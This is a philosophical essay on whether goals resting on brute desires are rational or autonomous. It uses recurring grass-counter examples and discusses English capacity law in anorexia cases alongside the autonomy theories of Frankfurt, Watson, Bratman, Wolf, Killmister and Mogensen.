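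The plain counter can make the same mistake Mara made with the letter. If his daughter's medicine depends on his mathematical fees and he gives up that work to count the grass on every lawn in the county, he is irrational to adopt that goal, even though counting was harmless when he did it on Sunday afternoons. If he is retired and his afternoons are free, he may adopt it. He doesn't have to show that counting is better than bowls or stamps. As long as it isn't clearly worse, he can choose it because he likes grass.

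The joyless counter may act on his desire in fewer circumstances. If nothing else he could do that morning would give him any more pleasure or do anybody any good, he has nothing better to do and might as well act on his desire. But few people are in that position for long. Once he discovers that he enjoys swimming, or a neighbour asks for help with her shopping, he has a reason to do something else and only his desire to set against it.

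## From judging the goal to judging the agent

Suppose the joyless counter's neighbour does ask for help with her shopping, and he goes to the park anyway. She might say that counting is a pointless goal, that he was unreasonable to go this morning, or that he is an irrational man. People often move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but each needs its own evidence.

### A goal, a morning and a man

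An irrational attitude need not make an act irrational. The mistaken counter believes, against all his evidence, that counting will cure his sister. If his doctor has also told him to walk every day, and he would go to the park for that reason alone, it is sensible for him to walk there despite his irrational belief about counting.

An irrational act need not come from an irrational desire either. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith imagines facing a delicious dish that he knows is very bad for him. He wants pleasure, but he wants to be healthy more. Nothing is wrong with either desire, but he gets carried away by the smell and eats the dish. Smith calls this locally rational, because he took effective means to the pleasure he wanted, and globally irrational, because he did not satisfy his desires in proportion to their strength.

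We can't tell much from one such meal about whether Smith is an irrational person. We usually call something a lapse because the person could have done better. To criticise Smith himself, we need to know how he behaves in other circumstances, such as whether he tends to notice that his desires conflict and whether noticing changes what he does. A year of such dinners would be better evidence than one, though even then he might have the capacity to resist and seldom use it.

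Nor can we infer that someone is fully rational from the fact that each of his acts is. Sergio Tenenbaum argues in the Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action V* that an agent could comply with every principle of instrumental rationality in everything he does and still fall short of ideal rationality, because he lacks virtues such as courage. For example, a man who drops each goal as soon as it frightens him is never incoherent, since he never keeps an end while refusing the means, but he will not achieve anything that requires courage.

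We may already assess people in this way with words like "imprudent" and "selfish". Michelle Mason argues that when we call someone unjust, deceitful or imprudent, we evaluate how she regulates her actions and attitudes in light of the reasons that bear on them. If so, a neighbour who calls the joyless counter selfish is criticising him as a reasoner. But she would need to know more than what he did this morning, since he may have spent every other day this month carrying her shopping.

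Even a well-supported judgement about someone's capacities may apply to only part of his life. Rawls's grass-counter might be able to follow a proof and change his mind when he finds an error in it, yet be unable to reconsider his counting in the same way.

### Weakness, compulsion and wantonness

In "Practical Unreason" (1993), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith look at agents from two perspectives. From the intentional perspective, we explain what someone does by what he wants and how he believes he can get it. The reluctant counter goes out because he wants to count grass and believes there is grass in the park. He takes the deliberative perspective when he is making up his mind and thinks about the options themselves and what there is to say for each, for example that his family is expecting him and that the lawn can wait. In a rational person the two perspectives fit together, because he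 most wants to do what he judges best. They conflict in the reluctant counter, whose deliberation favours his family but who acts on his desire to count.

Pettit and Smith use this picture to argue that weakness of will and similar conditions are failures of reason of a distinctively practical kind. The reluctant counter may have every fact right and draw the correct conclusion, and still go wrong because his desires do not follow it. Pettit and Smith reject two common accounts of these conditions. One treats them as practical failures, perhaps of self-government, but not as failures of reason. The other treats them as failures of reason, but only because the person must have overlooked something or reasoned badly, as he might in chemistry.

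A weak-willed person acts against his judgement although he could have resisted, whereas a compulsive person could not have resisted. A wanton, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, does not care which of his desires moves him, so he has no judgement about them to act against.

Weakness and compulsion are hard to tell apart from outside, because they can lead to the same behaviour. Smith's lecture suggests looking for a capacity for self-control. He supposes that if he pictured his mother's disappointed face at the crucial moment, he would choose the healthier food. In that case he has the capacity, and others can criticise him for not using it. What works differs from person to person, so whether someone can control himself is largely an empirical matter. The reluctant counter is weak if he knows that thinking of his daughter at the breakfast table would keep him at home, and takes care not to think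 of her. If he has tried this and everything else he can think of, and still ends up on the grass, he is probably compulsive. Smith allows that people who cannot control their impulses may have an excuse even when they seriously harm someone.

The plain counter has none of these conditions, provided he would leave the lawn for a good enough reason. The joyless counter might have any of them. If he decides each morning that his neighbour's shopping matters more, and goes out to count anyway, he is weak or compulsive. If it never occurs to him to ask what he should do, he is close to being a wanton. But if he asks, finds that nobody needs him and nothing else appeals to him, and counts for an hour, he has reasoned well. His desire is the same in each case, so we cannot infer from it which condition he has, if any.

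### "I just want to"

Pamela Hieronymi explains why people can ask for reasons for some attitudes and not for others. On her account, someone who believes that it will rain has settled for himself whether it will rain, and someone who intends to count the north lawn has settled whether to count it. Since the attitude embodies his answer to a question, others can ask for the reasons he takes to bear on that question, and he is *answerable* for the attitude. Hunger settles no question, so nobody can sensibly ask a hungry man to defend it.

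In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005), Angela Smith applies a similar idea to things people never decide to do, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday. The friend can fairly ask for an explanation, because what people notice and remember often reflects what they think is important. On her view, we are responsible for an attitude if others could in principle ask us to justify it, which they can when it reflects our judgements about what matters.

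Brute desires are an awkward case for her view, because they may not reflect any such judgement. David Shoemaker has objected that some attitudes express who a person is even though that person could not give reasons for them. For example, a mother may still love a son who has done terrible things, and be unable to defend her love. One reply is that "he is my son" is a good reason to love him. But the plain counter cannot say anything like that about grass, so his desire may be fully his own even though he cannot justify it.

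A man with a brute desire to count is still answerable for his goal, because a goal involves an intention. When his wife asks why he turned down a week's work, he may say, "I just want to count." In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguishes replies that reject the question "Why?" from replies that answer it. A man rejects the question if he says he did not realise he was doing the thing, but he answers it if he says he is doing it for no particular reason. In the same way, someone who says he has no money in his pocket has answered the question of how much he has.

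By Anscombe's standard, the man who counts has answered his wife, though perhaps not well. Hubin would say he has given her some justification, and Quinn would say none. Either way, she can reply that his wanting to count does not justify losing a week's pay, and he then has to defend himself or give in.

The counter might also use the same words to decline to answer. He might mean that his mornings are none of her business, and so challenge her right to ask. He may still think he could justify himself to someone with that right, such as a business partner relying on his fees. Or he might say them wearily, because he has found that no reason affects whether he goes. Then he is asking her to treat his counting like a cough, as something to cure or put up with.

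Someone who calls the counter irrational assumes that he can recognise reasons and change what he does because of them. She therefore confirms his practical standing even as she finds fault with him, and doesn't treat his counting like a cough. Not every criticism involves this assumption. Nobody expects a fish to explain itself, but Smith's lecture describes one that goes to the wrong place for food because someone has rigged its surroundings. He says that its picture of the world is defective from the standpoint of reason, since acting on it does not get the fish any food.

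If the grass-counter's wife decides instead that he cannot respond to reasons about grass, she has less reason to blame him, but she may also stop consulting him about it. A similar legal finding can allow other people to decide what happens to someone's body.

### Refusing food

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which people restrict what they eat, usually out of an intense fear of gaining weight, and become dangerously thin. *Addressing the false dichotomy between autonomy and preservation of life* (2025) puts the death rate at about five times that of other people the same age. Patients often refuse treatment.

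In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and doctors who think that a patient can't must prove it. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), the court first asks whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. The person lacks capacity only if they can't do at least one of these things and the cause is a condition that impairs or disturbs the way their mind or brain works. The court should not start from the diagnosis. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide.

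So the law, like the philosophers, separates a bad choice from an inability to choose. In anorexia the difficult question is usually whether the patient can use or weigh the information. A woman may be able to describe exactly what starvation does to the heart and still refuse to eat. Perhaps fear prevents her from giving any weight to what she knows, or perhaps she has weighed it and cares more about being thin. She may say and do the same things in either case.

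The Court of Protection's *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia* (2025) concerned a 25-year-old woman who had lived with anorexia since she was about ten and weighed about 19 kilograms. In 2023 another judge had ruled, as she wished, that feeding her by tube under restraint was not in her best interests. She had been through this six times and described it as torture. Her parents and aunt now asked the court to lift the ruling because they feared she would soon die. Mrs Justice Arbuthnot lifted it. She said people with anorexia do not always lack capacity, but she found that Patricia did, after hearing unchallenged evidence that the brain shrinks as the illness takes hold.

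The judge could reach this conclusion without disapproving of Patricia's values. Patricia repeatedly said she wanted to live, but would not or could not eat enough to stay alive. A psychiatrist, Paul Robinson, had told the court in 2023 that when someone asked her to do anything that might make her gain weight, she did the opposite. He thought the illness stopped her from doing what she knew was in her own interests, which is a compulsion in Pettit and Smith's terms.

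Some of the evidence suggests she had more control than this. In one week in May 2023, she raised her intake from 700 to 1,200 calories a day, as she had promised. She improved significantly but then deteriorated again. She could apparently act on her wish to live for a while but could not keep it up, and neither "weak" nor "compulsive" describes that very well. Arbuthnot concluded that the freedom the earlier ruling had given Patricia "has laid an impossible burden on her".

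By July 2026 Patricia was detained in a specialist unit under a different statute, the Mental Health Act 1983. The unit had just stopped giving her food by mouth and was feeding her entirely by tube, using restraint and sedatives. She told the court that she had the capacity to decide about feeding, and that she was still willing to eat and drink. In the Court of Protection's *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)* (2026), Mr Justice Peel made no final decision about her capacity, but found reason to believe that she lacked it. He also explained that under the 1983 Act, the clinician in charge can treat a detained patient's mental disorder without her consent even if she has capacity. Proving her capacity would therefore not have given Patricia the right to decide about feeding. According to the law firm Hill Dickinson's *Court of Protection considers interaction between Mental Health Act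 and Mental Capacity*, her way of challenging the treatment would be judicial review.

### What patients and doctors say

Research by the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan has made philosophers and lawyers doubt that the usual tests of capacity detect every problem with a patient's decision-making. In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) held semi-structured interviews with ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents about ways of thinking that might affect a patient's competence to refuse treatment. The patients also took the MacCAT-T, a standard interview for assessing capacity, and filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms.

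Tan and her colleagues found two kinds of problem: difficulty processing thoughts and changes in what the patients valued. They concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways that traditional legal approaches miss. With ten interviews, they could identify a problem that nobody had thought to test for, but they couldn't estimate how common it is.

Researchers often cite a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with anorexia, who on average were 27 years old and had been ill for nearly nine years. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians judged 46 to have full capacity and 24 to have diminished capacity. On the MacCAT-T, 43 had full capacity and 25 had diminished capacity. These figures count strongly against assuming that every patient lacks capacity. The totals are similar, but they don't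 show that the two methods identified the same women. And if changed values can undermine capacity without affecting how well someone understands and reasons, both methods might have missed some of the women affected.

Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia have the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, gave an imaginary case to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in the United Kingdom and 85 in the United States. In Japan, 23 per cent thought that such patients lacked this capacity, compared with 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States. These physicians put more emphasis on the patient's pathological values than the others did.

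In an earlier survey of psychiatrists, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent agreed that a patient who refuses treatment does so because of the illness, and that the refusal does not fully reflect her true wishes or personality. In mild anorexia, 69 per cent thought that patients were choosing behaviour such as dieting, but in severe anorexia, 59 per cent thought that they were not. These surveys show what doctors believe about patients, which affects how doctors treat them, but do not measure what any patient can do.

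For *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women aged 15 to 26 who had, or had recently had, anorexia. They generally thought that compulsory treatment was appropriate when a patient's life was in danger. Their relationships with their parents and the staff mattered more to them than whether anyone had restricted their choices.

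### Pathological values

Anorexia might impair a person's competence in several ways. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* notes that patients may be unable to choose recovery even though they want it, or unable to act on the choices they make. These count as failures of practical reason on Pettit and Smith's account. But the same work also mentions patients who come to value being thin more than life itself. Such a patient may do exactly what she judges best. She may also have no false beliefs, unlike the patients in *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* who do not want to die but do not see that they are in immediate danger.

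One proposal is that such a value is *pathological* because it comes from the illness, so decisions based on it may not be competent. The usual objection, which *The ability to value* endorses, is that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. If they did, anyone with unusual priorities could lose the right to refuse treatment. English courts have sometimes protected such people. In 2015 the Court of Protection held that a woman had capacity to refuse dialysis that would probably have saved her life, even though she refused it largely because she felt she had lost her "sparkle" and did not want to grow old without it.

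A defender of the proposal can reply that it concerns where a value comes from, not what the value is. A ballet dancer might also put thinness before her health, but the proposal does not apply to her if no illness gave her this priority. This reply only partly succeeds. Doctors diagnose anorexia partly by the patient's intense fear of gaining weight, so her attitude to thinness is part of the evidence for the illness that is then supposed to discredit that attitude. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar complaint, that assessors reason in a circle when they presume a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia.

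Other evidence that the value is foreign to her would break the circle. If a woman of thirty with a settled life and no interest in her weight starts to starve herself after an infection, we can compare her new values with her earlier ones. Patricia had been ill since she was about ten, so she had no earlier adult values to compare. Some patients change their minds about compulsion after treatment, but this does not prove that they were incompetent before it. People who leave a religion often disown their former values too, and they were not incompetent while they held them.

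*The ability to value* suggests asking instead whether the patient can value things at all, and making this a further condition of capacity. This avoids ranking her values, and it suits the many patients who report that their values conflict. But nearly everyone who faces a hard decision has conflicting values, so conflict alone cannot show that she is unable to value. And a woman who calmly puts thinness first seems fully able to value things.

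Her desire to be thin may even be brute, meaning that she wants it for no further reason. Parfit could say that she has strong reasons to care more about staying alive, and call her preference irrational. Hubin would deny that the preference itself is irrational, though he could point out that starving will frustrate her other desires. Neither would have shown that she lacks capacity. To show that, we need to know whether anything else she cares about could lead her to eat. If she would eat to be well enough for her sister's wedding, she is weighing thinness against other things, even if she gives it too much weight. If she desperately wants to be there and still can't take a mouthful, that is evidence that she is unable to weigh them, whether or not her desire to be thin is brute.

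Looking for such evidence means taking seriously what the patient says, and some writers doubt that courts do this. According to *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, no court has ever found that a woman with anorexia had capacity to make decisions about nutrition and hydration, although some of the women went to great lengths, including distressing treatment, to show that they had considered their decision carefully. Each finding may have been correct, perhaps because only the most severely ill patients reach court. But the same pattern would appear if judges treated every argument a patient gave as a symptom, in which case nothing she said could help show that she had capacity.

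A person who loses the right to make a decision may still influence it. Mental Health Law Online's *Case (Non-forcible treatment of anorexia)* reports the June 2025 case of FF, a woman with anorexia who lacked capacity. The judge ruled that forcing treatment on her would be futile and highly burdensome, and so not in her best interests. Courts have sometimes gone further and held that letting a patient decide was in her best interests. Kitzinger (2024) quotes the lawyer Alex Ruck Keene, who finds it somewhat odd to say this of someone the court itself has found unable to make the decision.

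It is less odd if practical standing comes in degrees. A person who cannot weigh food against death may still be able to say what force-feeding is like, explain what she fears about it, and keep a promise for a week. Patricia lost her case in 2025, but Arbuthnot met her twice, and Patricia was still emailing her objections to the court on the day the judge was writing the judgment.

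## Autonomy and goals that rest on brute desire

A court need not ask whether what a patient wants is really her own before finding that she is able to make a decision. Philosophers who write about autonomy do ask this, because they want to know when a person governs herself, so that her goals belong to her and don't just occur in her. Brute desires are a hard case because someone who wants a thing for no reason can't say that she made the desire her own by seeing a reason for it.

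Four men who count grass help to show where the main theories disagree. The plain counter has a brute desire to count and is glad of it. The reluctant counter has the same desire but wishes it did not move him to count. The mistaken counter hopes that counting will cure his sister and is content to act on that hope. The superstitious counter acts on the same hope but disowns it. He admits that the evidence is against the cure and thinks he should stay at home, but cannot shake the conviction that his sister will get worse if he stops counting.

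The reluctant counter is also irrational, but unlike the goals of the mistaken and superstitious counters, his desire does not depend on a mistake.

### Wanting to want it

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug to understand them better, without wanting the craving to make him take any. He has a second-order desire to crave the drug, but no second-order volition in favour of the craving.

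Frankfurt then describes three addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving is in an obvious sense his. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may plan carefully how to get the drug and even have some desire to refrain, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt says he takes the drug freely, since he also wants the craving to move him.

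Frankfurt was writing about free will, but many later theories of autonomy developed from his. His account does not require a first-order desire or a second-order volition to rest on a reason, since he says that people may form second-order volitions on any basis or none. So the plain counter governs himself even if he cannot say why he is glad to be moved by a love of grass. The mistaken counter does too, because his belief can be false and badly supported without affecting whether he wants his hope to move him. The joyless counter would too if, like the willing addict, he wanted his desire to move him.

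Frankfurt later applied a similar thought to love in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), where he argues that love need not be a response to the worth of its object. A father usually finds his children valuable because he loves them, not the reverse, and his love gives him reasons to look after them. If Frankfurt is right, some of the most important goals in people's lives rest on no prior reason but are no less their own. But by love he means a kind of care that people cannot give up at will, so a man who would cheerfully switch from grass to bowls likes grass but does not love it.

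### Watson's regress objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asks why a second-order volition should have any special authority, given that it is just another desire. Suppose the reluctant counter wants his concern for his family to win. Watson would say that this adds one more desire to the conflict without explaining why it is more his own than the others. The counter might not care whether his second-order desires prevail, in which case he would be a wanton about those. A third-order desire would not help, because the same thing could happen at that level and every level above it.

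Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He replied that a person can identify with a first-order desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. He imagines someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If we ask this man whether he wants to want that, he can properly say that the question does not arise. His commitment has already settled it, so he is not overlooking it or being indifferent to it.

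Watson thinks this reply stops the series arbitrarily if "decisive" means only that the person refuses to go any higher. If the commitment is what gives a desire its authority, he thinks the reply gives up the theory, because the hierarchy no longer explains that authority. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, and Watson thinks they usually do. They ask what is most worth doing rather than which of their desires they want to act on.

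Frankfurt later added that a person must be satisfied with her higher-order desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, explain this as having no aversion to it at a still higher level. This seems a better place to stop the regress, since lacking an aversion is not a further desire that needs its own endorsement. But people can lack an aversion for bad reasons. A depressed man might go along with his desire to count just because he no longer has the energy to mind. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, reports that Michael Bratman and David Velleman raised a similar worry about second-order volitions, which may come from depression or ennui.

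### Valuing and desiring

Watson's own theory depends on the difference between desiring a thing and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees nothing in favour of injuring the man, not even some good that other considerations outweigh. Watson says that a person's values are roughly the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that these values determine what she does. A kleptomaniac's thefts seem unfree because his desire to steal moves him regardless of what he values.

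Watson argues that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, so this theory need not rule out goals that rest on brute desires. Nobody without an appetite for food could fully understand why other people care about dining. Someone who has never wanted tobacco may be unable to understand why anyone would end a fine meal by inhaling smoke. Yet most of us would be sorry to lose our appetite for food, even if tasteless capsules kept us healthy. We think it good both to have the appetite and to indulge it.

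The plain counter can think the same about counting. He may believe that an afternoon doing what he loves is well spent, and that he would lose something if he stopped loving it. This value depends on his brute desire but is distinct from it. But he should make sure that the desire is not temporarily distorting his judgement. If he thinks well of counting only when he has the urge, and regrets it every evening, his good opinion of it is poor evidence of what he values.

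The joyless counter sees nothing good in counting, so his counting does not express his values, but it need not frustrate them either. Watson describes an unfree action as one in which a person's own will prevents him from getting what he most values. When the joyless counter values nothing else he could be doing, his desire to count does not keep him from anything he values. His counting then seems to be neither an exercise of self-government nor a failure of it.

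### Bratman's policies

Bratman looks for something that has more authority than a desire but need not be a judgement of value. As Killmister explains Bratman's view, a person endorses a desire when she has a self-governing policy of treating it, or what it is for, as a justification when she reasons about what to do. The plain counter might have a policy of giving some weight to counting grass whenever he plans a free afternoon. On Bratman's view, such policies have authority because they organise a person's thought and action over time, which a passing second-order desire does not do.

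Policies are useful when people have more worthwhile options than they can pursue, as Mara did when she had to choose between teaching and diving. She could adopt a policy of giving weight to her desire to be under water without claiming that diving was the better career. Bratman's theory therefore suits goals that rest on brute desires. But he does not think a person endorses a desire if she acts on it only to get rid of it. A man who counts blades of grass to quiet an urge that would otherwise torment him is counting only as a means to relief.

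Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether someone could have such a policy while believing that the desire gives him no reason. If he could, they doubt that treating the desire as if it gave him a reason could make it his own in any important sense. If he couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to thinking that the desire does give him a reason, which is close to the kind of judgement Bratman hoped to avoid. Bratman could reply that people often give something weight without having a view on whether it gives them a reason. For example, a family may always take its holiday in the same village, and plan around this, without believing that the village is better than others or that the custom is pointless.

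### Wolf and the ability to respond to reasons

Susan Wolf argues that a person's actions can fit her attitudes without her being responsible for them. In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), she imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up admiring his father and, like him, comes to imprison and torture people on a whim. He wants to be the kind of man who does these things. Wolf doubts that he is responsible for them, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that they are wrong. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she argues that a responsible person must be able to recognise good reasons and act on them.

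Wolf's subject is responsibility, but other philosophers have used similar requirements in accounts of autonomy. For the grass counters, her requirement concerns what they can respond to, not whether they have reasons for their goals. If the plain counter would drop his notebook and run to help a child who fell into the pond, his reason controls his goal even though no reason led him to adopt it. If a frank talk with his sister's doctor could change the mistaken counter's mind, he is able to respond to the evidence but is failing to do so. If nothing could change his mind, he lacks that ability, however happy he is with his goal. So a goal that rests on a brute desire can be more autonomous than one for which the person thinks he has an excellent reason.

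A stricter theory might require that people actually get their reasons right. Killmister argues that this would turn autonomy into "orthonomy", or rule by what is right, and make it hard to explain what is wrong with paternalism. If eccentric choices did not count as autonomous, someone who stopped the plain counter for his own good would not be interfering with his autonomy. Wolf's requirement is less open to this objection because a person can have an ability and still make mistakes.

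### Where the desire came from

Frankfurt allows that someone else might have deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks both people could then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

Many philosophers think that autonomy depends more on a person's history than the accounts of Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman suggest. Suppose that a man cares only about sailing until a neuroscientist changes his brain while he is asleep. He wakes up with a desire to count blades of grass, a belief that counting them is part of a good life and a policy of making time for it. He now meets the conditions for autonomy in all three accounts.

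John Christman's test is whether a person would feel alienated from her desire if she knew where it came from. Killmister explains that a person is alienated from a desire when she cannot reconcile it with her understanding of her own life, which is more than being dissatisfied with it. If the plain counter learned that his love of grass came from watching his father tend cricket pitches, he would probably be pleased. The sailor might be horrified to learn about the neuroscientist. However, a thorough neuroscientist could also have made him indifferent to such a discovery. Christman's test therefore has to exclude tampering with the reflection it relies on.

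Alfred Mele considers how the attitude arose, whatever the person would think about it now. Mogensen (2025) describes one condition of this kind in *Once More, Without Feeling*. A person fails it if their behaviour depends on values that they cannot shed and that they have because a process bypassed their capacity to control their own mental life. If the sailor cannot shed his new values, he fails it even if he is delighted with them.

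But a condition that excluded every desire that arose without the person's control would exclude most tastes, since nobody reasons himself into a fondness for something like grass. The plain counter can pass Mele's condition for two reasons. First, he could probably lose interest in counting if he worked at it, so his attachment may not be unsheddable. Second, his taste developed alongside abilities he could have used to resist it, whereas the neuroscientist bypassed abilities the sailor already had. The second reason is weaker for tastes people acquire as toddlers, who have few such abilities to bypass.

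### Comparing the verdicts

The table shows whether each man's counting would be autonomous if we treated each philosopher's main condition as a test of autonomy.

| | Plain counter: brute desire, endorsed | Reluctant counter: brute desire, disowned | Mistaken counter: irrational goal, endorsed | Superstitious counter: irrational goal, disowned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
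| Watson | Yes, if he values counting | No | Yes | No |
| Bratman | Yes, if he has a policy of giving counting weight | No | Yes, if he has a policy of acting on his hope | No |
| Wolf | Yes, if he could stop for a good reason | Only if he could have stayed at home | Only if evidence could change his mind | Only if he could have stayed at home |
| Christman | Yes, if he could accept where the desire came from | No | Only if he could accept where the hope came from | No |
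| Mele | Yes, unless a process like the neuroscientist's gave him the desire | No | Doubtful | No |

None of these conditions excludes the plain counter merely because he has no reason for his desire. They differ most on the mistaken counter. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman consider how his goal fits with his other attitudes, and it fits well. On Christman's test, the result may depend on why he believes in the cure. If he discovered that he believes in it only because he cannot bear to lose his sister, he might feel foolish for having hoped, or he might think that any loving brother would feel the same. Mele's verdict is uncertain because Mogensen cites him among philosophers who think that autonomy may require competence in finding out the relevant facts, and the mistaken counter misreads a year's evidence.

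Wolf's answer about the reluctant counter differs from those of the other theories because her condition concerns an ability. If he could have stayed at home, he had the capacity to govern himself and did not use it. The other theories assess what he did with that capacity this morning. Mele, for example, holds that a self-controlled person's intentional actions agree with that person's better judgement. So Wolf can say that the reluctant counter is able to govern himself, and Mele can say that he failed to, without contradicting each other.

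### Disowning a desire that is one's own

Disowning a desire, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving, may not be enough to make it alien to him. Sayre-McCord and Smith distinguish a desire's strength from its stability, or robustness. A woman might want to watch late-night films as strongly as she wants to play the guitar regularly. If new experience and reflection would weaken her desire to watch films but not her desire to play, the second desire is more robust. They hold that a desire is a person's own, in one important sense, if it is robust enough to be characteristic of her.

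It does not matter whether the desire is robust because it survived careful thought or because it comes from addiction or a childhood trauma. An alcoholic may sincerely wish she did not want to drink, but her desire to drink may still be central to who she is. In contrast, a student who comes home from college every couple of months with new ideals may hold each one passionately, but none is yet her own. By this test, all four men's desires to count are their own if those desires have lasted for years and would survive reflection and new information. The mistaken counter's desire might fail, because it would disappear if he gave up his belief about the cure.

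Sayre-McCord and Smith think that autonomy requires more than acting on a desire of one's own. They distinguish it from freedom, which they think requires only that a person's actions and attitudes respond appropriately to her reasons. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that he is doing wrong. They think he acts freely, because he is responding to the humanity he and Jim share. But he does not act autonomously, because an autonomous person acts on her values, which in turn respond to her reasons. On their account, to value a thing is to desire it and believe that it is good.

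This standard is harder for the plain counter to meet than Frankfurt's. He has to believe that counting is good, and that belief has to respond to his reasons. If everyone has a reason to do what they want within the limits that Smith describes elsewhere, the plain counter's desire may give him a reason to count. If Quinn is right that a desire alone gives no reason, his reason has to come from his enjoyment. So whether his counting is autonomous may depend on whether brute desires give reasons.

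Killmister objects to the idea that people simply endorse or disown their desires. Her examples are named after the characters Woody Allen plays in his films, who know their neurotic desires are unjustified but still treat them as reasons to live a certain way. A person might have a phobia of karaoke, know that karaoke is harmless, and still come to see avoiding it as part of who she is. More seriously, some people sabotage their own careers or relationships. They may think the desire to do so is unreasonable but still act on it because it seems to express their true selves.

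On Frankfurt's original theory, such people are autonomous because they want these desires to move them. They are also autonomous on Bratman's theory if they treat the desires as reasons. They may not be autonomous on a theory that requires only that people not be alienated from their desires, because they find these desires unreasonable. Killmister thinks each of these verdicts leaves something out. In another of her examples, Sally is afraid of flying and drives to her holiday, although she knows that planes are safer than cars. If she drives only to avoid the terror, Bratman would say she has not endorsed her fear. But if she thinks of strong emotions as a guide for her life, she would treat her fear as a reason while still regarding it as irrational.

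Killmister therefore measures autonomy along three dimensions:

- *Self-definition* is the extent to which a person takes the desires and emotions she has to be reasonable.
- *Internal self-realisation* is the extent to which she intends to do what she thinks she has most reason to do, and intends it because she thinks so.
- *External self-realisation* is the extent to which she does what she intends to do, because she intends it.

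When Sally treats her fear as a compass, she scores badly on self-definition and well on the other two dimensions. Killmister uses "reasonable" in a weak sense. A person takes a desire to be reasonable as long as she does not judge it irrational, unfitting, morally inappropriate or deficient by some other standard she applies to it. A brute desire can therefore count as reasonable without any justification. The plain counter, who has no complaint about his desire, scores well on all three dimensions.

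The reluctant counter might see nothing wrong with wanting to count grass but think that his family matters more. Alternatively, he might think both that his family matters more and that the desire itself is absurd. In that case he would resemble Killmister's "doubly unwilling addict", who rejects her craving as a reason for taking the drug and also thinks it unreasonable to have the craving. Killmister says that this addict is less autonomous than one who only thinks that other things matter more, and that the usual theories of autonomy cannot distinguish between the two.

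On Killmister's view, people lose some autonomy by having a desire or emotion that they think unreasonable, even if they never act on it. She argues that self-government includes governing what one is like as well as what one does, so a person whose attitudes persist against her own standards is not fully governing herself. But Killmister also describes a museum exhibit that invites visitors to drink from a fountain mounted in a clean, unused toilet, which disgusts even people who know that it is clean. If a woman thinks her disgust is silly and drinks anyway, it seems odd to say that she governs herself less well than someone who feels no disgust. Although she has less control over her feelings, she may have shown more self-control by drinking despite them.

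### An agent without feelings

Most of these examples involve people who feel cravings, fears or pleasures. Mogensen argues that an agent could be autonomous without feeling anything of the kind. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot, and stipulates that she meets the following conditions:

1. She can determine what she does by rational reflection, which may include endorsing some of her desires and rejecting others.
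2. Her reflection involves judgements about what is good or what she ought to do, and these judgements can guide her behaviour.
3. Her judgements are coherent and reasonably accurate, and she responds to them appropriately.
4. She is competent at finding out about the world, her options and their likely consequences.
5. Her history does not include the kinds of manipulation that undermine autonomy.

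These conditions combine requirements from many of the rival theories. Mogensen claims only that together they are enough for autonomy, so he does not have to decide which are necessary. None refers to emotion, pleasure or pain.

Quinn and Smithies disagree about whether radio man lacks a thought of goodness or a felt attraction, but Mogensen thinks that either would be enough to make sense of what he does. If Artemis judges that a library is worth saving and sets out to save it, her judgement makes sense of what she does even though she feels nothing about the library. This example is a response to the possible objection that someone who felt nothing could have no motives that made sense of her actions.

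Smithies objects that a belief about what is good can only pass on a justification that it gets from somewhere else. Mogensen answers that we can require the belief to be justified. He sees no reason to think that only feelings could justify it, and suggests intuition and other people's testimony as alternatives. He also doesn't think Artemis is a problem for Humeans who say that every motive includes a desire. They could accept that, in some possible minds, a single mental state is both a belief that something is good and a desire for it.

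If Artemis had radio man's disposition, or a similar disposition to count blades of grass, neither a feeling nor a judgement would make sense of her acting on it. She would still be an autonomous agent, because she would still have the abilities that Mogensen lists. But she would not be using those abilities when she acted on the disposition. So an agent can be autonomous in general and still have a particular goal that is not autonomous.

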